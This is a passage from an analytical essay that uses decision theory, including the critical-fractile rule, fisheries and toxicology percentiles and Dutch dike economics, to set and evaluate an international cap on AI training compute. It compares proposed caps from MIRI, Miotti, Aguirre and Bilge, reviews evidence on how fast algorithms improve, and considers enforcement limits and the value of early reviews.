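An HC5, the 5th percentile of species sensitivity, often lies outside the data. When scientists rank 15 species by sensitivity, a common formula places the most sensitive at 1/16, or about the 6th percentile, so the 5th percentile is below every measurement. *Deriving site-specific clean-up criteria to protect ecological receptors (plants and soil invertebrates)* warns that such estimates depend more on the assumed curve when the percentile is lower or there are fewer species. For 35 chemicals with large datasets, *Comparison of model-averaging and single-distribution approaches to estimating species sensitivity distributions* repeatedly drew 15 species at random, estimated HC5 with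 five kinds of curve, and compared the results with the value from the full data. Some estimates were too high and others too low, but errors in estimates of danger-onset compute cannot be checked this way.

The assessment factor has a drawback too, because it hides the risk regulators are accepting. Suppose negotiators took the 5th percentile of danger-onset compute, 24.71, and divided by ten for safety. The resulting cap of 23.71 is at the 1.6th percentile. With a standard deviation of 1, the same procedure would put the cap at the 0.4th percentile. If negotiators want a lower risk than 5%, they should choose and state a lower percentile.

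Setting a limit at the HC5 means accepting harm to a few species to protect the rest, while setting a compute cap at the 5th percentile means accepting a 5% chance that the treaty permits dangerous training runs for everyone.

### When neither the shape nor the costs are settled

Negotiators might agree on a mean, a standard deviation and an acceptable probability p of overshooting, but on neither R nor the shape of the distribution. Cantelli's inequality, a standard result in probability, gives the highest cap that keeps the risk at or below p for every possible shape:

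c = mean − SD × √((1 − p)/p)

| Acceptable chance of overshooting | Cap for a normal distribution (log10 FLOP) | Cap that works for any shape (log10 FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 27.49 | 25.55 |
| 20% | 26.32 | 24.00 |
| 10% | 25.44 | 22.00 |
| 5% | 24.71 | 19.28 |

This guarantee is much stricter than Scarf's rule, which gave a cap of 25.33 for the cost ratio that corresponds to 10%. Scarf's rule weighs the risk of overshooting against the benefits of a higher cap, while the guarantee leaves those benefits out. At a 20% risk, the guarantee is strict but usable. At 5%, it would ban even training runs a thousand times smaller than the one that produced GPT-3's first arithmetic, so anyone who wants a risk that low needs to make some assumption about the shape of the probability distribution.

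### Dikes built to a stated cost

Dutch engineers faced a similar choice after the North Sea flood of February 1953, which killed more than 1,800 people. *Economic Decision Problems for Flood Prevention* (van Dantzig, 1956) derived the height of the dikes from their cost and the value of what they protected, rather than from a chosen acceptable probability of flooding.

In his simplest version, the yearly chance of a flood is p₀ at the present height and falls to p₀ × e^(−αX) if the dikes rise by X metres. Each metre costs k, a flood destroys goods worth V, and δ is the interest rate. The cost of building plus the expected value of all future losses is smallest when

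X = (1/α) × ln(p₀ × V × α / (δ × k))

At the optimal height for a flood defence, the last centimetre costs as much as the flood damage it prevents. The flood probability is a result of this calculation, whereas a fisheries council chooses its probability as an input.

Van Dantzig had only rough estimates of most of these quantities, and the fuller version of his model also needed the rate at which the land was sinking. He first took the most pessimistic reasonable value of every input, which gave a height of 6.73 metres. He judged that combination rather too pessimistic and settled on about 6.00 metres as safe enough. Pessimistic inputs also compound when setting a compute cap. Lowering the mean from 28 to 27, raising the standard deviation from 2 to 3, or raising R from 9 to 99 would alone lower the central cap of 25.44 by between 1.0 and 2.1 orders of magnitude. Making all three changes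 lowers it by 5.4, to about 10²⁰ FLOP. If negotiators set each input to match the worst fear of a different delegation, the cap will be lower than any delegation thinks is right.

But excess caution was cheap for the Dutch. The extra 73 centimetres would have cost about 31 million guilders at van Dantzig's lowest estimate of building costs, and would have cut the chance of a flood about sevenfold. He valued the goods at risk at up to 10 billion guilders. An extra margin of five orders of magnitude in a compute cap could cost far more.

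He thought no calculation could settle the value of human lives, so he left it to the authorities as a factor by which to multiply V. Stating the costs still helped, because it showed how much the factor mattered. With α at 2.6, doubling V adds only 27 centimetres to the dike's height. Delegations that disagree about R can likewise calculate how much the cap changes with R before they give up on agreeing the costs. They may find that they disagree less about the cap than about the principles behind it.

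Stating the costs explicitly also lets people see when a standard is out of date. Eijgenraam (2009), in *From optimal to practical safety standards for dike-ring areas*, points out that van Dantzig's solution returns the dikes to the same flood probability after each investment. If the economy is growing, a flood does more damage each decade, and Eijgenraam finds that planners should instead keep the expected yearly loss within a fixed range. If a treaty names only a percentile, later negotiators can't tell whether a change in the costs of error should change that percentile.

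### Repeated observation and recoverable errors

Catch limits, chemical standards and dikes resemble a compute cap in that someone has to set a number before knowing the level at which harm begins, or how high the sea will rise. But their regulators have data. Fisheries scientists reassess a stock every few years, laboratories can test more species, and van Dantzig had tide records going back to 1888, although he still had to extrapolate to floods higher than any in the record. For danger-onset compute, the only data are training runs that seem to have been safe, and we can infer little from them about how much more compute it would take for danger to begin.

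Most of the other errors are also recoverable. An overfished stock can usually rebuild if managers cut the catch, and the Dutch closed the broken dikes before the next winter. This helps explain why a P* of 40%, which corresponds to a cost ratio of only 1.5, can be reasonable for fish, though it would be hard to defend for a system that might escape human control. Percentiles of 20 or 40 are also near the middle of the distribution, where its shape matters little, so fisheries councils have largely avoided the tail problem that a high R creates.

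Van Dantzig doubted whether expected loss suited his own decision, because a society may not face enough comparable risks for gains and losses to average out. A fishery council that manages dozens of stocks has less reason to worry, since one bad catch limit does not ruin the rest. His doubt applies fully to a worldwide compute cap because it is a single decision.

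## Working out what cost ratio a proposed cap implies

Most people first meet a compute cap as a number that someone has already proposed. They can judge it by running the critical-fractile rule backwards. The rule sets F(c), the chance that danger begins at or below the cap, equal to 1/(1 + R). Solving for the cost ratio gives

R = (1 − F(c)) / F(c)

which is the odds that danger begins above the cap. Take a cap of 10²⁴ FLOP and the central distribution, with its mean of 28 and standard deviation of 2 on the log10 scale. The cap is two standard deviations below the mean, so danger has a 2.3% chance of beginning below it and a 97.7% chance of beginning above it. Dividing the second by the first gives 43. Anyone who holds these beliefs and supports this cap is acting as if an order of magnitude of overshooting does 43 times as much harm as an order of magnitude of undershooting. If that ratio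 seems wrong to them, they should want a different cap. (The implied ratios and the other applications of the rule in this section are worked here from illustrative inputs.)

### Proposed caps and legal thresholds

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets out MIRI's draft in full. The draft prohibits training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and requires approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP. Post-training, including further training of models that predate the agreement, may use at most 10²³ FLOP. People may keep using older models of any size. MIRI's *Summary* of the draft repeats all three numbers and cites an estimate that about 30 models had used more than 10²⁵ FLOP by 2025.

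Two years before that draft, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) set its "Moratorium Threshold" at the same 10²⁴ FLOP. The treaty would also ban the possession and use of systems above the threshold, so GPT-4 would have had to be withdrawn. Between 10²¹ and 10²⁴ FLOP, developers would have to follow rules on matters such as information security and outside audits. In a companion paper, *Taking control*, Miotti and Wasil (2023) urged the United States and the United Kingdom to adopt national caps immediately.

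Anthony Aguirre's 2025 essay *Keep the Future Human* works through an example with a training limit of 10²⁷ FLOP, more than any developer had used at the time. It adds a limit of 10²⁰ FLOP/s on how fast a model runs.

*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) describes another proposal, by Tolga Bilge, with two limits. Only a joint international laboratory could train models above 10²³ FLOP, and nobody could train one above 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

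Existing legal thresholds trigger duties rather than cap compute. The European Union uses 10²⁵ FLOP to identify models with "systemic risk", and California's SB 53 uses 10²⁶ to define a frontier model. Putting 10²⁵ into the formula gives an R of 14 under the central distribution, but for a threshold of this kind the cost of undershooting is the cost of tests and reports, not the loss of the model.

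A threshold for duties should be lower than a cap, because an unnecessary report does less harm than an unnecessary ban. Both treaty drafts follow this pattern. Under the central distribution, MIRI's monitoring threshold implies an R of 740, about 17 times the ratio for its cap. If setting the limit too high does the same harm in both cases, these ratios imply that an order of magnitude of needless monitoring does about one seventeenth as much harm as an order of magnitude of needless prohibition, which is believable. The legal thresholds are ten and a hundred times higher than MIRI's cap. A reader of MIRI's post on the forum LessWrong warned that policymakers might dismiss 10²⁴ for that reason, and suggested that lawmakers chose their numbers more for political feasibility than for safety.

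### The implied ratios

| Cap in FLOP | Proposal | R if danger centres on 10²⁶ (low) | R if danger centres on 10²⁸ (central) | R if danger centres on 10³² (high) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10²³ | Bilge, outside the joint laboratory | 14 | 160 | 290,000 |
| 10²⁴ | MIRI; Miotti | 5 | 43 | 32,000 |
| 2.5 × 10²⁵ | Bilge, for everyone | 1.6 | 9 | 2,100 |
| 10²⁷ | Aguirre | 0.45 | 2.2 | 160 |

A ratio of 0.45 means that undershooting is more than twice as bad as overshooting. Few people who campaign for a cap believe that, so supporters of 10²⁷ presumably expect danger to begin well above 10²⁶. In Aguirre's essay, the training limit is mainly meant to prevent runaway superintelligence, while liability and licensing manage less capable systems. The high distribution fits that danger, and under it the cap implies a ratio of 160. Scher and colleagues want to halt progress before AI can automate AI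 research, a danger that probably begins at lower compute. The central distribution fits that better, and under it their cap implies a ratio of 43. On this reading, Aguirre's proposal puts more weight on catastrophe even though its cap is a thousand times higher.

People with the same values can still disagree about these caps. With an R of 43, someone who accepts the central distribution wants a cap of 10²⁴ FLOP, while someone who accepts the high one wants 10²⁸. People with very different values of R can also want the same cap. Someone who accepts the low distribution with an R of 5 wants 10²⁴ FLOP, as does someone who accepts the high one with an R of 32,000.

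Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, notes that signatories may have stronger or weaker beliefs about both the risks and the benefits of AI, though his example assumes that they broadly agree. Signing a common cap wouldn't confirm that they do, and the agreement could break down as they learn more. Suppose research halves the standard deviation from 2 to 1 and leaves both means unchanged. The signatory with the low distribution now wants a cap of 10²⁵ FLOP, and the one with the high distribution wants 10²⁸. Delegations would do well to record why they accepted a cap.

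The proposals also count compute differently. Scher and colleagues define a training run as computation that optimises a model's parameters. Aguirre also counts the compute used to prepare data for fine-tuning and, if a model was trained on a larger model's output, the compute used to train the larger model. A small model trained this way could therefore exceed Aguirre's limit but not Scher and colleagues', even though Aguirre's limit is higher.

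### How far to trust an implied ratio

A small change in the cap implies a large change in R. Under the central distribution, a proposer who rounded to the nearest power of ten to get 10²⁴ could have had any R between 24 and 81 in mind. The assumed standard deviation matters even more. With a mean of 28, the same cap implies an R of 32,000 if the standard deviation is 1 and an R of 10 if it is 3. If a critic calculates an absurd ratio from one distribution, the proposer may just be less certain than the critic about where danger begins.

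The calculation also changes if a catastrophe has a fixed cost K. The ratio is then K/a, where a is the marginal cost of undershooting, and it equals the inverse of the hazard rate at the cap. For a cap of 10²⁴ FLOP, K/a is 7 under the low distribution, 36 under the central one and about 15,000 under the high one.

Comparing these ratios with estimated costs is a useful test. The earlier worked case put the benefit of one more order of magnitude at $5 trillion over five years and the loss of everyone now alive at $80,000 trillion. With those figures and the central distribution, an R of 43 means that each order of magnitude of overshoot adds only a 0.27% chance of extinction. Many people who worry about AI would estimate a higher chance, so for them a cap of 10²⁴ FLOP is, if anything, too loose.

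The same cap is much harder to defend under the high distribution. An R of 32,000 would require each order of magnitude of overshoot to add a 197% chance of extinction, which is impossible. If the cost of overshoot is fixed instead, a supporter would have to be 93% sure that passing the onset kills everyone. MIRI considers catastrophe the most likely outcome if anyone builds superhuman AI with present methods, so it may not find 93% unreasonable. Someone less pessimistic who expects danger to begin near 10³² FLOP would need to count future generations, or value the benefits less, to support this cap.

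### Braking in the fog

MIRI believes that today's frontier models are not yet dangerous in the way it worries about, but its proposed cap is 1/500 of the compute used to train Grok 4. No finite cost ratio could justify a cap that low if every training run up to Grok 4's level were certain to be safe.

MIRI's image of braking in fog before a cliff doesn't justify a cap of 10²⁴ FLOP. The fog stands for a wide distribution and the cliff for a high R, and together they are a good reason to stop. But a driver who brakes stays on road that has already proved solid, whereas this cap is below the compute already used in training, so it is more like reversing. To justify it, MIRI needs some reason to think that the dangerous level of compute is falling, or that training runs may already have passed it.

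MIRI gives both reasons, and the rule can represent them. The edge moves because algorithms improve. MIRI expected its agreement to take effect one or two years after publication, by which time the same compute would train a more capable model. If the compute needed falls threefold a year, the mean of the central distribution drops from 28 to 27.5 after one year and to 27.0 after two. The cost ratio implied by the cap then falls from 43 to 25 after one year and to 15 after two. This makes the cap easier to defend, but two years of that progress account for only a factor of nine out of the 500. The compute needed would have to fall about 22-fold a year to account for all of it. MIRI says newer data show progress much faster than threefold a year but gives no rate.

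Existing models may already be dangerous, because nobody can be sure what they can do. MIRI points out that tests can predict real-world behaviour poorly and miss some of a model's capabilities, and that companies say they can't rule out their models giving novices substantial help with biological and chemical weapons. In the earlier calculation for safe experience, this doubt is the chance ε that danger could have begun without anyone noticing. With the central distribution and Grok 4 as the frontier, a cap of 10²⁴ FLOP implies an R of about 340 if ε is 10% and 76 if it is 50%. Doubt about existing models therefore makes a cap below the frontier defensible, though at a higher cost ratio than 43.

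A better defence, which MIRI does not make, is that its draft lets people keep the models they have, so a developer who could train at 10²⁵ FLOP instead of 10²⁴ would mostly produce systems no better than ones already in use. Undershooting therefore does little harm below the frontier and much more above it. Suppose that each order of magnitude of training compute below Grok 4's is worth a tenth as much as one above it. Under the central distribution, a cap of 10²⁴ FLOP is then justified if overshooting is only 4.3 times as bad as undershooting above the frontier. If every order of magnitude had the same value, a ratio of 4.3 would put the cap at 1.7 × 10²⁶ FLOP. This defence doesn't work for Miotti's treaty, because the treaty takes the existing models away.

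MIRI calls its cap a gamble that nobody can train a superintelligence with 10²⁴ FLOP and the methods that exist before the agreement, but it doesn't state the odds. Scher and colleagues consider even a 10% chance of human extinction unacceptable, and observe that societies take strict precautions against risks hundreds of times less likely. Under the central distribution, the chance of losing the gamble is 2.3%. If passing the onset had an even chance of killing everyone, the extinction risk would be about 1.1%, only nine times lower than 10%. By its own standard, MIRI should then want a lower cap, unless it expects danger to begin later than the central distribution implies. Scher and colleagues were also trying to balance effectiveness against political viability, which may partly explain why the cap isn't lower.

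### Caps that inspectors cannot enforce

Some of MIRI's considerations fall outside the rule. One is whether to aim only at preventing superintelligence or to stop all progress beyond today's models, as someone worried about job losses might prefer. Negotiators have to choose which danger to prevent before they estimate any probabilities. Another consideration is that ordinary people should not break the rules by accident, which is why monitoring starts no lower than 10²² FLOP.

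Enforcement matters more. A run of 10²⁶ FLOP on 100,000 chips is far easier to notice than a run of 10²⁴ FLOP on 1,000 chips. MIRI accepts that this favours higher thresholds but gave the point little weight. In the forum discussion of MIRI's post, one reader thought superintelligence might need only 10²⁰ FLOP, or about 27 hours on a single H100 chip. The reader argued that enforcing a cap that low would be very impractical, so the plan should not depend on it.

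That objection is sound, so the rule needs an extra step. With linear losses, the expected loss keeps rising as the cap moves above the ideal one. If the ideal cap is too low to enforce, the best choice is therefore the lowest cap that inspectors can enforce. Other measures have to deal with any danger that begins below that cap.

MIRI's draft leaves clusters of up to 16 H100s outside monitored facilities. Sixteen of these chips pass the 10²² FLOP monitoring threshold in about a week, and MIRI concedes that inspectors probably can't reliably track even clusters of that size. Under the central distribution, an R of 999 gives a cap of 6.6 × 10²¹ FLOP, which the same 16 chips reach in five days. A negotiator who insists on a ratio that high is therefore asking for inspections of very small groups of chips, and the cost and intrusion of those inspections should be counted as costs of undershooting.

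A cap can also fail even if everyone obeys it. Finke points out that a limit below current practice would not pause AI, because better data and algorithms would keep improving the models developers are still allowed to train. Scher and colleagues therefore propose restricting research too. Monitored runs could use only techniques from an approved list, so an unfamiliar method would be evidence of forbidden research. If these restrictions worked, the probabilities behind the cap would stay valid for longer.

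### People order too close to the average

Even negotiators who accept the rule may not follow it. Economists have tested how well people solve the newsvendor problem when they know every number in it, and most do badly, with errors in a consistent direction.

In *Decision Bias in the Newsvendor Problem with a Known Demand Distribution*, Schweitzer and Cachon (2000) had 34 MBA students at Duke University order stocks of an imaginary product, the "wodget", for 30 rounds. Wodgets sold for 12 francs, and unsold ones were worthless. The students knew that demand was equally likely to be any whole number from 1 to 300. In half the rounds a wodget cost 3 francs, which makes the critical fractile 75% and the best order 225. In the other half it cost 9 francs, which makes the fractile 25% and the best order 75. Before choosing, students could look up the profits and the chance of selling out for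 any order. Afterwards they saw the actual demand and their earnings. One student, picked at random, received the winnings in dollars.

A computer error spoiled one student's data. The other 33 ordered 177 wodgets on average when the best order was 225, and 134 when it was 75. In both cases they moved from the average demand of 150 toward the best order but stopped well short of it. Their orders did not improve significantly over the rounds.

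The rounds with expensive wodgets resemble a compute cap, because the best order is below the average. A fractile of 25% corresponds to an R of 3. An order of 134 is at the 45th percentile of demand, which implies an R of only 1.2, so the students behaved as if excess stock were barely worse than a shortage. This error reduced their expected profit by 61%, compared with 5% in the rounds with cheap wodgets.

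Schweitzer and Cachon then tested 44 students who had studied the newsvendor problem the year before. For some of them, demand ranged from 901 to 1,200, so they could not lose money whatever they ordered. They still ordered 1,093 when the best order was 1,125, and 1,022 when it was 975. Risk aversion can't explain this, because it would make people order too little in both conditions. Schweitzer and Cachon were left with two explanations. People may start from the average and adjust too little, or they may dislike finding out afterwards that their order was far from demand.

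Davis and Flicker repeated the first experiment with 40 students at each of two universities, after registering their plan (*Replication Report for “Decision Bias in the Newsvendor Problem”*, 2023).

| Experiment | Average order when 225 is best | Average order when 75 is best | Implied R when the true R is 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schweitzer and Cachon | 177 | 134 | 1.2 |
| Davis and Flicker, Cornell | 196 | 131 | 1.3 |
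| Davis and Flicker, Texas at Dallas | 178 | 135 | 1.2 |

Davis and Flicker review earlier work in which professional purchasing managers make the same mistake, and it persists when people play a hundred rounds. Zhang and Siemsen (2019), in *A Meta‐Analysis of Newsvendor Experiments*, combined 24 papers and found that the pull towards the centre was very stable, but the difference in its strength between high-margin and low-margin products varied a good deal from study to study.

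Much more practice does help. *Experience Minimizes the Pull-to-Center Effect in Newsvendor Decisions* describes experiments in which people could adjust their orders almost continuously. According to an account of this research, Culverhouse College of Business' *Why We Get Inventory Wrong and How to Get It Right*, participants received feedback every few seconds, saw hundreds of outcomes and made better decisions. But treaty negotiators will set perhaps one cap, and may never learn at what level of training compute the danger would have begun.

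### The same pull in a negotiated cap

In the expensive-wodget rounds of the original experiment, students moved their orders about 21% of the way from average demand to the best order. Suppose negotiators agree on the central distribution and an R of 9, then choose a cap by judgement and make the same error. The best cap is 25.44 on the log10 scale, or 2.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP, but they would set it at about 27.5, or 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP, roughly a hundred times too high. Their expected loss would be nearly three quarters higher than the minimum, and their cap would imply an R of 1.5 instead of 9.

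The true error could be smaller or larger than this, because the students faced modest stakes and a known distribution, and neither of their critical fractiles was as low as 10%. *Newsvendor Decisions under Stochastic and Strategic Uncertainties* (2025) cites an earlier experiment in which people strayed further from the best order when demand was more variable. This suggests the error may be larger for a quantity as uncertain as danger-onset compute.

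*Newsvendor “Pull-to-Center” Effect* explains the pull with a model of people learning from past rounds, but a treaty body has no past rounds to learn from. Anchoring could still affect negotiators, though their anchor might be the compute of the largest existing model, a legal threshold such as 10²⁶ FLOP, or the midpoint between two delegations' opening offers, rather than the average of anyone's distribution. Each would pull the cap towards itself, so an anchor below the best cap would pull the cap down. Negotiators' dislike of being proved wrong would push the cap up whenever R exceeds 1, because a cap at a low percentile usually turns out too strict and they can expect to be blamed for it.

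The implied ratio can reveal a pull towards the middle only if negotiators have written down their cost ratio and probabilities beforehand. A cap of 10²⁷ FLOP implies an R of 2.2 under the central distribution, but an outsider can't tell whether the drafters drifted towards the middle, thought the two errors nearly equal, or expected danger to begin later. A treaty body could therefore settle both inputs first, calculate the cap, and ask anyone who wants a different number to say which input is wrong or what the rule has left out. Some evidence from business suggests that calculation is worthwhile. Schweitzer and Cachon cite a study of a fashion manufacturer in which orders calculated by an algorithm raised profits by about 60% compared with the orders its managers had chosen unaided.

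## Adjusting the cap as algorithms improve and evidence arrives

A newsvendor's order only has to be right for one day. A compute cap stays in force for months or years, while better algorithms and data lower danger-onset compute and negotiators may learn more about where it lies. The critical-fractile rule gives the best cap for a single date, so drafters also have to decide how long a cap should last and what should change it. (The caps in this section are worked here from illustrative inputs. They use the central distribution.)

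### How far the onset moves

Suppose better methods divide the compute needed for any given capability by g each year. Every possible value of danger-onset compute then falls by log10 g orders of magnitude a year, and the best cap falls with it:

cap after t years = cap today − t × log10 g

With g = 3, the best cap falls by 0.48 a year. For a cost ratio of 9, it drops from 25.44 today to 24.96 after one year and 24.48 after two.

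A treaty that fixes one cap for two years must set it somewhere on this path. If overshooting did harm only while it lasted, the average chance of overshooting during the two years should be 10%, which puts the cap at 24.94. But if one dangerous training run can do permanent harm, the 10% limit should apply at the end of the term, when the chance is highest. That puts the cap about 0.95 below today's best value, at 24.48, or 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. (The exact answer is a few hundredths higher, because undershooting is more likely early in the term.) A treaty can avoid some of the loss from undershooting early in the term by scheduling a lower cap for the second year. A cap of 24.96 for the first year and 24.48 for the second lets developers use three times as much compute in the first year, and the risk at the end of each year is still 10%.

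### How fast algorithms improve

The threefold figure comes from a 2024 study by Ho and colleagues. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) reports that the study used 231 language models from 2012 to 2023 and found that the pretraining compute needed for a fixed performance halved every 8.4 months, with a 95% interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. At that rate, the compute needed falls by a factor of 2.7 a year, with an interval of about 1.8 to 6.3. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) still gives a range of two- to sixfold from a 2024 study. But Ho and colleagues' data end before the first reasoning models and exclude post-training.

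Most later estimates are higher. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) combines estimates of models' capabilities with their training compute and release dates, and gets sixfold a year, with results for individual model families ranging from one- to fiftyfold. For models with the best algorithms of their time, it gets ninefold. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) covers models from 2023 to 2025 that reached some level of capability with less training compute than any earlier model. Its median result is 16-fold a year and its weighted average is 60-fold. Its forecast for the following year, which also takes other studies into account, is 20-fold, with an 80% interval of 2 to 200. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a best guess of tenfold, with an 80% interval of 2 to 50. At the low end, *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under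 Compute Slowdowns* (2025) gets 3.5-fold from two families of open models.

The next table reworks the example for R = 9.

| Yearly gain | Source | Fall per year (orders of magnitude) | Cap fixed for two years (FLOP) | Years until the best cap is 10²² FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Ho and colleagues | 0.48 | 3.0 × 10²⁴ | 7.2 |
| 6 | *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | 0.78 | 7.6 × 10²³ | 4.4 |
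| 10 | Epoch AI | 1.00 | 2.7 × 10²³ | 3.4 |
| 20 | MIRI, expected | 1.30 | 6.8 × 10²² | 2.6 |
| 60 | MIRI, weighted average | 1.78 | 7.6 × 10²¹ | 1.9 |

The last column shows roughly how long negotiators can keep lowering the cap before inspectors can no longer enforce it, since sixteen H100 chips can perform more than 10²² FLOP in about a week. Barnett (2026) warns in *The Closing Window* that compute limits would probably become infeasible if algorithmic progress continued, for example once a single consumer chip could train a catastrophically dangerous model. At recent rates of progress, revising the cap extends its usefulness by a few years.

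The faster rates also help explain why MIRI's own cap is 500 times lower than the compute used to train Grok 4, since 20-fold progress per year compounds to a factor of 400 over two years.

None of these rates is well established. Epoch AI calls the evidence "pretty shoddy", mainly because developers often keep their training compute secret and few benchmarks stay useful for long. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, performed about as well and used roughly a fifth of the compute. Extrapolating from that pair would give an implausible gain of 5¹², or about 240 million-fold, a year.

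Uncertainty about the rate widens the distribution, and more so the longer the cap lasts. If the logarithm of the yearly gain is normally distributed, Epoch AI's interval implies a standard deviation of 0.545 orders of magnitude a year. After t years, the standard deviation of danger-onset compute is

√(2² + (0.545 × t)²)

With tenfold progress, this lowers the cap from 23.4 to 23.1 for a two-year term and from 20.4 to 18.7 for a five-year term. A single H100 reaches 18.7 in under an hour and a half. Few governments would agree to a cap that low, so fixing the cap for five years is hardly feasible if progress is close to tenfold.

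### Choosing the right rate

Some of the high estimates may overstate how quickly new dangerous capabilities will arrive. They include models that matched an older capability with little compute by learning from a larger model's outputs, a technique called distillation. Epoch AI points out that distillation reduces the compute needed for an existing capability but doesn't make a higher one achievable with the same compute. The catch-up rate therefore matters most after someone has trained a dangerous model, when others can copy it with much less compute.

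The gain also depends on the size of the training run. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) tested the past decade's innovations in small runs and found that together they made training only 7.9 times as efficient at about 10¹⁵ FLOP. The estimate by Ho and colleagues implies a 22,000-fold gain over ten years. Much of the difference comes from a few changes that help large runs more than small ones. The biggest is the switch from LSTMs, an older kind of neural network, to the Transformer, the design behind today's language models. Extrapolated to 10²² FLOP, that switch alone makes training about 350 times as efficient. Epoch AI calculates that the study's results imply a 2.2-fold gain per year at 10²³ FLOP, but cautions that the experiments stopped at 10¹⁸ FLOP.

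If high onsets fall faster than low ones but stay in the same order, the same onset stays at the 10th percentile and falls at the rate for training runs of its own size. This makes the panel's job a little easier, because a treaty body with a cap near 10²⁵ FLOP needs to know how much more efficient runs of about that size have become, and can ignore a larger gain at 10³⁰.

Past rates may also be a poor guide to the next year. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham found that OpenAI's pretraining loss began to fall about seven times faster in early 2026. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that the loss had barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, and that one researcher suspects the shape of the curve is a measurement artefact. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, report METR's estimate that Anthropic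 is progressing at about twice its historical rate, with perhaps 80% of the acceleration due to AI. If efficiency gains have also doubled in pace, a threefold yearly gain has become ninefold, and a cap based on the old rate would be too loose within a year.

### Whether a cap slows progress

A cap could slow the algorithmic progress that undermines it, because researchers need compute to test new methods. In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, Barnett (2025) listed 36 pretraining innovations used in Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Where the paper that introduced an innovation gave enough detail, he added up the compute used to train all its models and estimated the speed of the hardware. The experiments in the original Transformer paper, for example, used about 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP on one machine with eight chips. Nine of the innovations took almost no compute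 to test, because they produce the same mathematical result more efficiently.

He then asked which innovations would have been possible under various caps. Limiting researchers to either the compute used to train GPT-2, a small model from 2019, or eight H100 chips would have ruled out only about half.

The study leaves out failed experiments, later tests at larger scale and work that companies kept secret, so the true requirements may have been higher. But researchers under a cap would use compute more carefully, and Barnett thinks his method overstates the effect of caps for that reason. The count also weights all innovations equally. The Transformer, by far the most valuable innovation in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, would have been legal under the GPT-2 limit. If innovations were weighted by value, even a strict cap might have prevented much less than half of the progress.

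Future innovations may need more compute. The compute used to develop innovations grew 2.5-fold a year, and if that continues, the median innovation that needs a measurable amount of compute will take 10²⁴ FLOP in 2028. Scher and colleagues' cap is also 10²⁴ FLOP, but it applies to each training run, whereas Barnett's cap applies to all the compute a researcher uses in a given period. Scher and colleagues' cap would therefore still allow many experiments that total more than 10²⁴ FLOP.

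The case that caps slow progress rests more on theory. In the model behind *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, halving the growth rate of compute also halves the growth rate of the length of tasks AI can complete. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) considers an extreme case in which better algorithms help only developers with enough compute to use them, so capabilities stop rising soon after compute does. But it adds that developers facing a lasting limit might learn to keep getting more out of small runs.

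Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* explains that an algorithm whose benefit varies with scale has to be tested at many scales. Researchers who aren't allowed to train above 10²⁴ FLOP can still invent such an algorithm, but they can't measure what it would do at 10²⁷. The cap would therefore probably both slow progress in large runs and make it impossible to know how much more dangerous a large run had become. That uncertainty makes it riskier to raise the cap later.

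If a cap halved the pace of progress, a tenfold yearly gain would become 3.2-fold, and the cap for a two-year term could be ten times higher. Negotiators shouldn't count on the slowdown in advance. Barnett thinks governments would probably need to restrict research as well if they wanted to hold back AI for more than a few months.

### The value of an early review

In the earlier worked case, overshooting cost $20 trillion per order of magnitude and undershooting cost $1 trillion a year for five years. R was 4 and the cap was 26.3. Suppose the treaty instead provides for a review after one year, and the reviewers will raise the cap if it has proved too low. Undershooting then costs one year's benefit instead of five:

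R = $20 trillion / $1 trillion = 20

The critical fractile falls from 20% to 4.8%, which lowers the cap to 24.7 on the log₁₀ scale, or about 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP. A commitment to review the cap early therefore justifies starting it about 45 times lower.

The cost of overshooting doesn't shrink in the same way, because lowering the cap later cannot undo a catastrophe and may not even remove the dangerous model. Barnett observes that a model trained on 10,000 or 100,000 chips can run on a few, and that the leading open models take up only about a terabyte. No government could easily prove to another that it had deleted every copy. If half of the harm built up year by year and stopped when the treaty was tightened, then with a one-year review overshooting would cost $12 trillion, R would be 12 and the cap would be 25.1. If all of the harm built up and stopped this way, R would still be 4.

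Option value is the benefit of keeping a choice open. Kenneth Arrow, whose inventory work underlies the critical-fractile rule, analysed it with Anthony Fisher in the 1974 paper *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*. They considered whether to develop a natural area when development is irreversible and people will later know more about what the area is worth. Even a planner who is indifferent to risk should be more reluctant to develop than the expected costs and benefits alone would justify, because a preserved area can still be developed later.

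Suppose negotiators are considering whether to raise a compute cap by one order of magnitude, with a 10% chance that doing so is dangerous. Allowing the increase now brings an expected benefit of 90% of $5 trillion and an expected loss of 10% of $20 trillion, for a net gain of $2.5 trillion. If the choice were now or never, they should allow it. But if they would know in a year whether it was dangerous, they could wait, allow it only if it proved safe, and then collect four years of benefit. Waiting is worth 90% of $4 trillion, or $3.6 trillion. Allowing the increase now is better than waiting only if the chance of danger is below 1/21, the critical fractile for R = 20.

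These figures are for fixed algorithms. When algorithms improve, a long term also has a drawback, because the cap has to be low enough for the methods available in the term's final year. The next table applies each fractile at the end of the term.

| Yearly gain | Cap for a five-year term, R = 4 (log10 FLOP) | Cap for a one-year term, R = 20 (log10 FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 26.3 | 24.7 |
| 3 | 23.9 | 24.2 |
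| 10 | 21.3 | 23.7 |

With threefold progress, the two effects roughly cancel. With tenfold progress, the treaty with yearly reviews can start with a cap more than a hundred times higher. So governments that care mainly about AI's benefits also have a strong reason to want frequent reviews.

### When a low cap produces no evidence

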